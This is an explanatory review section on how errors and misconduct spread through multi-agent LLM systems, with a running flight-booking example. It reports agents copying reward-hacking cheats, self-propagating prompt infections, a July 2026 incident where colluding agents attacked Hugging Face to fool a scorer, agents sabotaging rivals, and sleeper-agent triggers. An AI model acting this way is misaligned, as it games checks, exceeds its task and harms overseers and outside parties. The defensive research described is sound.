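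To predict the effect on the final answer, REPA multiplies the reactions along every path from the error to the end, and adds up the paths. Suppose C's mistake changes its report by 1 unit. F passes on 0.8 of the change, and T passes on 0.5 of any change in F's report. T also reads C's report directly and passes on 0.3 of any change in it. The total effect on T's decision is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.7.

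For a larger network, let *W* be a matrix with the strength of every link. REPA adds up

*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ,

where *I* represents the error's effect before it travels along any link, each power of *W* covers the paths with that many links, and *L* is the length of the longest path. If agents talk for several rounds, REPA treats each turn as a new node, so the sum always ends. It needs no threshold, which makes it suitable for pipelines.

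Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of agents running on three Qwen models. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the final change directly from the initial error. REPA had a much smaller advantage in predicting the size of the effect, with an average error between 0.22 and 0.24, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct method.

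They also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten areas. Seven areas are subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and the other three are sets of questions that require facts from several documents. REPA's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the ten areas. REPA can therefore help a designer find the more fragile of two arrangements, but it doesn't give the probability that either will fail.

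*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that tracking an error over many steps may add little to some predictions. Its method estimates the risk that each agent inherits from earlier agents. In sequential systems, tracking this risk over several steps raised the method's AUROC by only 0.03. AUROC measures how well a method separates right outputs from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

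The clearest result from Yu and colleagues is that an error's effect depends on where it enters. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six arrangements. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Most of these groups could tolerate one agent's mistake but had little protection against a mistake in a shared source. In the booking, the €280 fare was one agent's mistake until F wrote it in the trip file, which made it a mistake in a shared source.

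The researchers also used REPA to choose which agent should receive extra evidence from a document search. Compared with no search, giving evidence to that one agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens. Giving it to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens and was more accurate for two of the models but less accurate for the third.

### When longer chains remove errors

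In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that longer chains of agents had fewer errors. They ran 500 chains on ten general subjects, such as photosynthesis and black holes. The first agent in each chain answered a question, and each later agent read all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers scored every answer from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported claims.

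| Chain | First agent's hallucination score | Last agent's hallucination score | First agent's factual accuracy | Last agent's factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

Hallucination fell a lot, but factual accuracy also fell slightly because the later agents removed or damaged some correct details. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. They judged that the next agent corrected a false claim in 35% of cases, weakened it in 19%, left it as it was in 21%, and made it worse in 7%. In another 4%, the agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim. In 11% it deleted the claim, so the hallucination score fell partly because the agents said less.

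Each step in these chains also used a different model. The published averages imply that the order was always GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, then LLaMA-3-70B, so the last answer may have been better partly because LLaMA hallucinated less, regardless of what it had read.

A further test that changed the order of the three models helps separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it wrote first but about 0.33 when it wrote last, so reading earlier answers seems to have helped. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored about 0.27, so which model wrote last mattered nearly as much.

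Jamshidi and colleagues also planned chains of five and seven agents but reported results only for chains of two and three. In the three-agent chains, the second handoff reduced hallucination about as much as the first, so the results don't yet show where the improvement would stop.

The formula for a ten-step job helps to explain why some chains remove errors and others accumulate them. If agents keep spoiling a fraction *e* of the correct claims and repairing a fraction *c* of the wrong ones, the share of wrong claims moves towards

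*e* / (*e* + *c*),

wherever it started. Suppose each reviser spoils 10% of the correct claims and repairs 30% of the wrong ones, so that the share moves towards 25%.

| Wrong claims in the first draft | After one reviser | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34% | 30% | 26% |
| 5% | 13% | 18% | 23% |

The same agents can improve a poor draft and damage a good one when they revise it, and Jamshidi and colleagues started with answers that had plenty of room for improvement. Their later agents also revised an answer to the same question, whereas each step of a ten-step job does new work and can add new mistakes.

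The chance of correction probably differed even more. A model that has learned about photosynthesis can recognise a false claim about it without help. The agents in Xie and colleagues' experiments couldn't know from memory whether a data source had moved, and the attackers' wording discouraged them from asking. When the researchers fitted their model to the attacks, the correction rate *c* was between 0 and 0.02 in all six frameworks. At such low rates, a longer chain mostly means that more agents are misled.

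Today's fare to Oslo is a fact of this second kind. Adding five revisers who read the trip file would leave the €280 unchanged, because none of them could know the current price without asking the airline.

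## How cheating and harmful instructions spread

An outdated fare spreads because each agent accepts it as fact. Misconduct can spread through the same links. C's report might contain an order to skip the final price check and to repeat that order in every later message. Or P3 might notice that P1 and P2 approved their last ten bookings without checking the price, and stop checking too. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions could catch C's message, but it would miss the second case because P1 and P2 gave no instructions.

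### Instructions that pass themselves on

By 2024, researchers were studying instructions that spread themselves between language models. *Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) describes "infectious jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safety training and pass from one agent to the next. Lee and Tiwari (2024) introduced Prompt Infection, an attack in which a malicious prompt copies itself across connected agents.

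Suppose each agent that adopts such an instruction meets *m* agents that haven't seen it, and passes it to each with probability *p*. On average it creates *m* × *p* new adopters, so the number of adopters grows if

*m* > 1/*p*.

If *p* is 0.5 and each agent meets three others, each adopter creates 1.5 more on average, and one initial adopter leads to about 58 new adopters in the tenth generation. Growth slows once most of the agents an adopter meets have already seen the instruction.

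*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured *p* for ideas and goals that agents spread through ordinary messages. In several earlier attacks, a shared memory copied the text automatically, but here the messages had to persuade each agent. A language model repeatedly rewrote the messages, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

In one test, two agents talked, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Each agent had one file that the system loaded into its instructions whenever it started. Of the infected agents, 88% saved the message in that file, and 55% of their attempts to infect the next agent succeeded. The other 12% saved it elsewhere, and only 17% of their attempts succeeded, mostly because they never mentioned the message again. The average success rate was about 50%, so these messages would spread if each agent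 met more than two others.

The content often changed as it spread. Agents retold ideologies in their own words, and a message about American dominance turned into one about the type of computer the agents ran on. Messages with instructions to copy the text exactly changed much less.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found this kind of spread easy to prevent at present. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even to new messages the researchers developed to get around it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Giving agents a task also helped, mainly because it distracted them from passing the message on.

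The same approach failed on a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts, but none spread very successfully. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

Resistance varied with the model and the message. In a team of six coding agents, an ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the message asked for a specific action, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, while Sonnet still refused. Anderson suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the results may be weak partly because the ideas that would really spread among agents are hard to simulate.

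Agents also differ widely in how many others they infect, which an average doesn't show. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents infected by step 30 infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 62% of the spread. Groups running on Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a few "superspreaders", but no GPT-5.6 Luna agent infected more than three others.

An outbreak is more likely to die out when agents differ in how infectious they are. If every agent is equally infectious and infects 1.5 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out by chance about 42% of the time. With the same average but the unevenness measured for Kimi-K2.6, it dies out 81% of the time. A few harmless outbreaks are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

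### A bias that no message mentions

A warning helps only if agents can recognise what it describes. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied a less visible kind of transmission, in which text on one subject can shift a model's answers on an unrelated one. They tried every three-digit number on the small model Qwen2.5-7B and picked those that most increased its preference for a particular animal. They then told the first agent in a chain of six to favour one of these numbers and share its enthusiasm. They discarded the few runs in which any message named the animal.

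The first agent named the lion as its favourite animal 66 times as often after a conversation about the most effective number as after one about a random number. The ratio fell to 24 for the third agent and 6 for the sixth. The lion was one of the stronger cases. The effect on the sixth agent was statistically clear for only three of the ten animals.

The effect on honesty was tiny. Weckbecker and colleagues chose some numbers that made the model more truthful and others that made it less truthful, then tested a chain of three agents on questions about common misconceptions. The third agent got 74.2% right after the "truthful" numbers and 73.8% after the "deceitful" ones. The ICML conference lists *Thought Virus* with a subtitle that refers to "subliminal biases" instead of "viral misalignment", and the ICML version fits these results better.

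A filter for malicious content would find nothing in these messages, although an agent that suddenly started favoring a number might attract attention. The link between the number and the animal is also specific to one model, so agents running on other models could pass the number along without picking up the bias.

### Copying a colleague's cheat

Agents can also learn misconduct by seeing others get away with it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the predictions and analysis set before each experiment. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

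Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong. For example, a program might have to add two numbers, but a test requires 2 + 2 to give 5, so every correct program fails it. An agent can respond honestly by submitting a correct program anyway, or by stopping and reporting the problem. It can also cheat by adding a special rule that returns 5 for those inputs, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

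Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected by an automatic check. The check relied on the faulty test, so it accepted cheating submissions and rejected honest ones.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
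| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments with slightly different instructions. The 94% comes from teams in which an agent had cheated without being prompted to, and those teams may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% of agents cheated when they hadn't seen an accepted cheat, and 96% did after seeing one. The share rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Across ten comparisons, seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, which would raise a 7% rate to about 90%.

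Many agents cheated without having seen another agent cheat. Of the 68 agents working alone, 30 (44%) cheated, as did 33% of agents in the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

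Rejecting the cheats didn't stop agents from copying them. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the spread. An accepted cheat seems to give permission, and any working cheat shows how to pass a test that honest code can't. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

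### What stopped the cheating

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record showed a cheat but not whether the system had accepted it, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. Putting the warning in the record, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

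The habit carried over to new work mainly within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of second problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, barely more than the 32% in their comparison group.

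Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. No submission was labelled as accepted or rejected. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

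On the second problem, no agent copied the planted cheat, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The counts imply that four separate networks worked on this problem from the start, so the agents had not already learned to cheat on an earlier task. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem, and cheating may spread only on some tasks.

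Some of the cheating in the networks may not have been copying either. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. An agent can learn from a string of honest failures that honest work won't pass, even if nobody has cheated yet.

### Which models copy

In Vaid's experiments, seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

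In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ordering. They trained small models until the models learned to cheat on programming tests, then gave code from these models to other models as examples. The table shows how often the other models cheated on new tasks after seeing ten examples.

| Model | Cheat that resembled normal test settings | Cruder cheat |
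|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

The two studies tested different model versions and different cheats, so their results don't contradict each other. Claude Opus 5 copied cheats much less often than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's newer models may have improved. But neither study supports a general ranking of companies, especially since the same model could copy one kind of cheat four or five times as often as another.

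A low rate doesn't always mean a model is honest. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may not recognise the trick or may not be able to reproduce it, which could explain why most of the weaker models rarely copied it. That explanation doesn't fit Opus 5.5 in Vaid's tests, because the model understood the problem well enough to report it.

Hu and colleagues also handed code down a chain of agents, each learning from the previous one's passing submissions. Cheating tended to die out on ordinary tasks, because honest solutions diluted it. On hard tasks it often persisted, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of cheat became more common as the code came with more persuasive justifications.

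A simple calculation shows why hard tasks matter. Suppose a small share *x* of the passing submissions are cheats and each agent sees *k* of them as examples. About *kx* of the agents then see one cheat. If a fraction θ of those copy it, and agents that see no cheat pass honestly at a rate *u*, the new share of cheats is about

*kx*θ / *u*.

Cheating grows if *k*θ is greater than *u*. With five examples (*k* = 5) and a 10% chance of copying (θ = 0.1), *k*θ is 0.5, so cheating would shrink on a task that honest agents pass 80% of the time (*u* = 0.8) and grow on one they pass 30% of the time (*u* = 0.3).

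Cheating can also distort the record agents use to choose one another. In Hu and colleagues' tests, orchestrators sometimes sent more work to the agents that cheated, without cheating themselves. An automatic check that accepts cheating therefore improves dishonest agents' reputations and gives other agents a reason to copy them.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents cheated together in an evaluation that the company had meant them to do separately. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

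Much as in Vaid's experiments, the trouble began when many of the agents received tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of its targets. The stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and started joint projects to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

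They had already found answers that would have passed. They believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a cheat, but OpenAI's scorer did not check the record.

Most of the agents knew the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, calling it malicious, and a few others limited what they did. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

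METR had six days to review about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes, and some of their classifications went unchecked. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also used in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on Sol.

### Did the message board change the agents or attract them?

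Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents on the board may therefore have been misbehaving anyway, which could also explain why none of them reported the others.

Attraction probably explains much of who was on the board, but not all of what they did there. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% joined the attack, most of them within hours of another agent showing that the attack could work. Those that joined had gone from cheating on a test to attacking another company.

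New opportunities could explain some of that change without any social pressure, because the board gave agents tools and information that they would have struggled to get alone. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Some agents gave more than one reason.

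There are clearer signs that the agents influenced one another. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the others. One agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned that its task was impossible and noted "peers doing it". Another decided that it "should obey collective". Such statements may not reveal why an agent acted as it did, but self-interest can't easily explain why an agent would sacrifice its own task. Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes part of this to training that taught agents to work under an orchestrator, which may have made them too willing to defer to other agents.

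Measuring the board's effect would require comparing these agents with others that were equally stuck and equally ready to cheat but never found the board. METR had no such group. Vaid's experiments do have a proper comparison, and they show that seeing a colleague's cheat can make a model break a rule that it usually follows alone. The board probably attracted agents that were already cheating and then led many of them to do something worse, but it is unknown how many would have attacked Hugging Face without it.

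### When agents mistake obstruction for hostility

Misconduct can also spread through retaliation. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others. Each agent soon found that something kept undoing its work.

The agents had incompatible instructions but no ill will. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own code. The assumption was wrong at first, but each act of sabotage gave the other agents good reason to believe it.

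Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the conflict never ended. In the successful episodes, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted. Many then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

More capable agents still fought. Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can also use force more quickly. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents made a truce by agreeing to test which version of the program ran fastest and keep only that one. In one of them, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned the work their users had asked for.

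## Finding and isolating a failing agent

Whether an agent is mistaken, hijacked or cheating, the system's operator has to notice the problem, trace it to an agent, cut that agent off, repair the work that relied on it, and decide whether to use the agent again.

A failing agent can be hard to notice. Conventional programs often stop with an error message, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. In the Oslo booking, every agent reports success, and the error appears only when the airline charges €340 instead of €280. The travel agent T could check a random 10% of its bookings against the airline's records, but on average it would miss nine faulty bookings before catching one.

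### Why the last visible agent is often the wrong one

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 groups of agents. For each run, people marked the "decisive error" and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones allowed to adapt.

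In the booking, the price checker C took the €280 fare from an old web page, the flight-search agent F copied it into the trip file, and the travel agent T ended up paying €340. The decisive error is C's first report, but T is the natural suspect because the failure becomes visible when T pays. If the traveller replaced T, C could give the next travel agent the same wrong fare. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) separates the decisive error from the steps that carry it forward and from the final symptom.

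A failure doesn't always originate at the start of the chain. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly calculated that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the final answer. BLADE therefore examines handoffs between agents to determine whether the receiver introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.

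Researchers also disagree about what counts as the cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it as the step at which failure became inevitable. They blame an agent that misses an error it was supposed to catch, because the group could still have recovered until then. If the panel was supposed to confirm the fare with the airline, the panel is at fault under their rule, while C is at fault under the Who&When rule. Both answers help with repairs, because C needs a better source and the panel needs a better check. But a reputation system that lowers only one agent's score will punish a different agent under each rule.

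### What the log must contain

Chen and colleagues record which agent acted at each step, everything it could see, what it produced, and what its tools returned. They also keep each agent's instructions and the system's design. The Who&When logs contain mostly outputs, and they judged that developers couldn't reliably explain at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the logs alone. For example, if F outputs €280, developers need to see its input to tell whether C reported €280 or F misread €340.

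Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete logs and had a language model investigate them. It found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they showed it only the outputs, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

### Judges and replays

The simplest way to assign blame is to use a language model as a judge. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried giving the judge the whole log at once, giving it the log one step at a time until it found an error, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the error. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred.

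Replay tests whether a suspected step caused the failure by correcting that step and running the rest of the job again. Language models are partly random, so a single replay can mislead. If the job would have succeeded 60% of the time anyway, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the corrected step was to blame. A fair test needs many runs with the correction and many without it. Chen and colleagues raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% by adding replay. Liao and colleagues avoid rerunning the job by asking a model to predict what a correction would have changed.

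Later methods mostly improve what the judge reads. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces handoffs and repeated details backwards, so that the judge sees related steps together. On Who&When, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 46% of cases this way, compared with 28% when it read the whole log. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filtering the log first raised the best method's step accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, to 50.0%.

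Two newer benchmarks test attribution under different conditions. *Who&When Pro* creates 12,326 failures by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then planting an error, so the correct attribution is known. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. The table gives some of the strongest results of 2026.

| Failures | Method | Judge knew the task's correct answer | Right agent | Right step |
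|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 58 runs by hand-designed groups | Liao and colleagues | No | 74% | 33% |
| Who&When, 126 runs by automatically assembled groups | Guo and colleagues | No | 67% | 54% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | Luo and colleagues | Yes | 70% | 46% |
| Who&When Pro, three sets of planted errors | Guo and colleagues | No | 59–84% | 57–81% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 long runs | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | No | 51% | 24% |

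Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones because they stand out more. When BLADE flagged a step as introducing an error, that step was the decisive one 60% of the time in one set of planted errors, but only 12% of the time among the natural failures in Who&When. In 636 of 811 runs, a field in the log also revealed the planted step until Guo and colleagues removed the field.

In the LongRCA failures, the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly room prices as the total for two nights. A later check corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but left the accommodation total unchanged. Errors like this are hard to trace because so much plausible work follows them. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the judge found the right step in 52% of failures that began late in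 the run and 8% of those that began early.

People struggle with these logs too. When two people independently labelled the same LongRCA failure, they chose the same agent 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but a method that misses the official answer may still have found a reasonable one. Always naming the agent most often at fault in each type of task would score 40%, which makes the 51% score for identifying the agent less impressive.

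In all these benchmarks, the task is to find a single faulty agent. *AgentSoV* (2026) includes a test in which several agents can be faulty at once. GPT-5.5, reading step by step, identified the exact set of faulty agents in 8.3% of cases, no better than guessing (9.0%). A method that modelled how faults spread between agents reached 46.8%. By contrast, *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its evaluation because attribution on them was already nearly perfect.

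An operator that automatically removed the agent the judge named would therefore often remove the wrong one. The judge's answer is more useful for deciding where to look first.

### Detecting a bad agent before the job fails

Attribution begins after a failure, but other methods look for bad agents while they are still working. G-Safeguard, from 2025, converts what each agent writes into a list of numbers. It then feeds these lists and the graph of messages between agents into a graph neural network, a model that combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours. The network estimates which agents are compromised, and the system cuts the links that carry their messages. The graph adds information that no single message contains. For example, if all three panel members suddenly want to pay a new account, the graph may show that each had just received a message from C.

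He and colleagues (2025) scored the trustworthiness of messages and their senders using attention, the internal weights that determine how much a language model draws on each part of its input. They found that certain attention components respond to particular faults in a message. The method needs no separate judge, but it requires access to the receiving model's internal activity, which a company that rents a closed model usually doesn't have.

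Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if bad agents are rare. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 agents are faulty, and a detector flags 95% of the faulty agents and 5% of the sound ones. On average it flags 9.5 faulty agents and 49.5 sound ones, so the share of flagged agents that are faulty is

9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%.

Testing the flagged agents again with an equally good detector would raise this to 78% if the two detectors' mistakes were independent, which they probably aren't when both detectors run on the same model.

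Even at a 16% chance, pausing a flagged agent is worthwhile on average if the harm it would do is more than about five times the cost of pausing a sound one. If a wrong fare costs the traveller an extra €60, as it did here, a brief pause to check C's last few fares is worthwhile as long as it costs less than about €11. Cancelling everything C has ever contributed might cost more than that.

### Sleeper agents

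A sleeper agent behaves well until it meets a particular trigger, such as a certain airline or date. Before then, its record is identical to an honest agent's, so no formula based on the record can tell them apart. With 48 successes and no failures, C has a beta score of 0.98 whether or not it has a trigger. Testing exposes a sleeper agent only if a test contains the trigger. If one job in 1,000 contains it, 48 tests have a 5% chance of exposing the agent, and about 3,000 tests are needed for a 95% chance. An attacker can also choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

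Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, therefore combine each agent's record with a check of its current messages:

1. A small language model screens every instruction that one agent sends another, and passes those it confidently considers harmless.
2. A jury of agents with relevant skills votes on the rest. Each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score multiplied by its stated confidence.
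3. The result updates the sender's beta score, and an unsafe message counts for much more than a safe one.
4. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts all the agent's links and starts a replacement with the same role but none of the old agent's memory.

The tests covered programming teams in four frameworks, using five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They included five ordinary tasks for every harmful one.

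| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolate an agent after any failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Isolating agents at the first failed check blocked slightly more attacks but prevented much of the ordinary work. DynaTrust waits longer, which can leave an attacker active for many turns. In a run of 100 turns, the sleeper agent had attacked by turn 7, but DynaTrust didn't isolate it until turn 69.

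Most of the protection came from checking messages. Without the trust updates, the system still blocked about 80% of attacks, although it wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary tasks. The attacks were also fairly conspicuous, because Li and colleagues adapted them from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. A sleeper that changed one digit in a fare would be much harder for the screening model to detect. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a coordinated group of malicious agents could dominate a jury and clear one another.

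The low false-alarm rate also looks better in the test than it would in ordinary use. With one harmful task in six, about 89% of DynaTrust's alarms would be correct, but with one in 100, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make only about 30% correct.

### Limiting the damage

A circuit breaker automatically cuts an agent off once its failures reach a set limit. Suppose T stops using C after three wrong fares in any 20 bookings. If a broken price feed made half of C's fares wrong, the breaker would trip after six bookings on average. An honest checker that is wrong 2% of the time has less than a 1% chance of reaching the limit in a given set of 20 bookings. But a checker that cheats on 5% of bookings has only an 8% chance of reaching it, and a sleeper with a rare trigger might never trip the breaker. The breaker also depends on T learning the true fares promptly.

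Dividing agents into groups limits how far a failure can spread. If 60 agents share one trip file, a wrong fare can reach all of them, but if they are split evenly across six separate files, it can reach only ten. However, a useful correction then has to be made in all six files. The groups also have to stay separate in practice. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to work separately ended up on the same message board.

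Using several models can stop one planted instruction from hijacking every agent. It helps less with ordinary mistakes, since models from different companies often get the same questions wrong. A cap on what each agent can do works even when nobody notices a problem. For example, a €300 limit on T's card would have blocked the €340 payment.

Researchers have measured the effects of isolating and replacing failing agents, mixing different models, and tracing claims to their sources, mostly in small or simulated groups. The case for circuit breakers and for dividing agents into separate groups rests more on general engineering practice and on calculations like those above.

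The Gradient Institute, the Australian research organisation where Reid and colleagues work, has published two frameworks for choosing controls. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers agents under one organisation's control, and its list of failures includes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail together. The August 2026 report extends the analysis to agents that meet across organisational boundaries. In it, Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight methods rely on properties of current models that may not last. For example, people can monitor agents' messages only while those messages remain understandable to people.

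### Undoing the work and readmitting the agent

Cutting C off leaves €280 in the trip file. The links that lead back from the failure to C also lead forward to everything else that used its report, so a good log gives the operator a list of work to recheck. The list will contain mistakes if a model has inferred the links. BLADE keeps any link with an estimated probability of at least 30%. That threshold is sensible when looking for suspects, but an operator who undid everything on the list would cancel a lot of sound work. Some actions, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, can't be undone.

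There is less evidence about how to repair a failure than about how to find its cause. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether correcting the steps they identify makes a job succeed. But in *AgenTracer* (2026), a small model trained on failures labelled through replays and planted errors gave feedback that improved the performance of other groups of agents by 4.8 to 14.2%.

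Whether to readmit C depends on why it failed. If it read an outdated web page, it may only need a better source. If a malicious message hijacked it, a fresh copy without the old memory may be safe. But if the model itself contains a hidden trigger, a fresh copy will too, so DynaTrust's replacement would also be a sleeper agent.

Testing can support the decision when the fault is ordinary. To be 95% confident that the repaired C fails less than 1% of the time, its operator needs 299 correct checks in a row. DynaTrust requires much less evidence, and its replacement agent had a trust score of about 0.95 almost immediately. That is reasonable inside a company that knows what it has replaced, but in an open market it would let a cheating agent erase its record by restarting.

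### When the agents belong to different organisations

Finding and isolating a failing agent is easiest when one organisation runs every agent and has what Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach over the whole" system. Organisations lose that reach when their agents interact on a shared platform or the open internet.

Suppose another company runs C. T's company can stop T from using C, but it can't switch C off, inspect its instructions or replay its work. T's company may see only C's outputs. Chen and colleagues found that losing the rest of the log cut step accuracy from 30% to 17%. C's operator has the missing records but also has a reason to blame F. A contract could require each company to keep its agents' inputs and release them in a dispute, although this might expose confidential information about other customers.

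T could warn other buyers, but they would have trouble telling an honest warning from a competitor's attack. Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act on each risk, and find that for some risks no one is. Unless the market has an operator who can remove C, C can keep selling price checks to everyone who hasn't heard about the €340 ticket.
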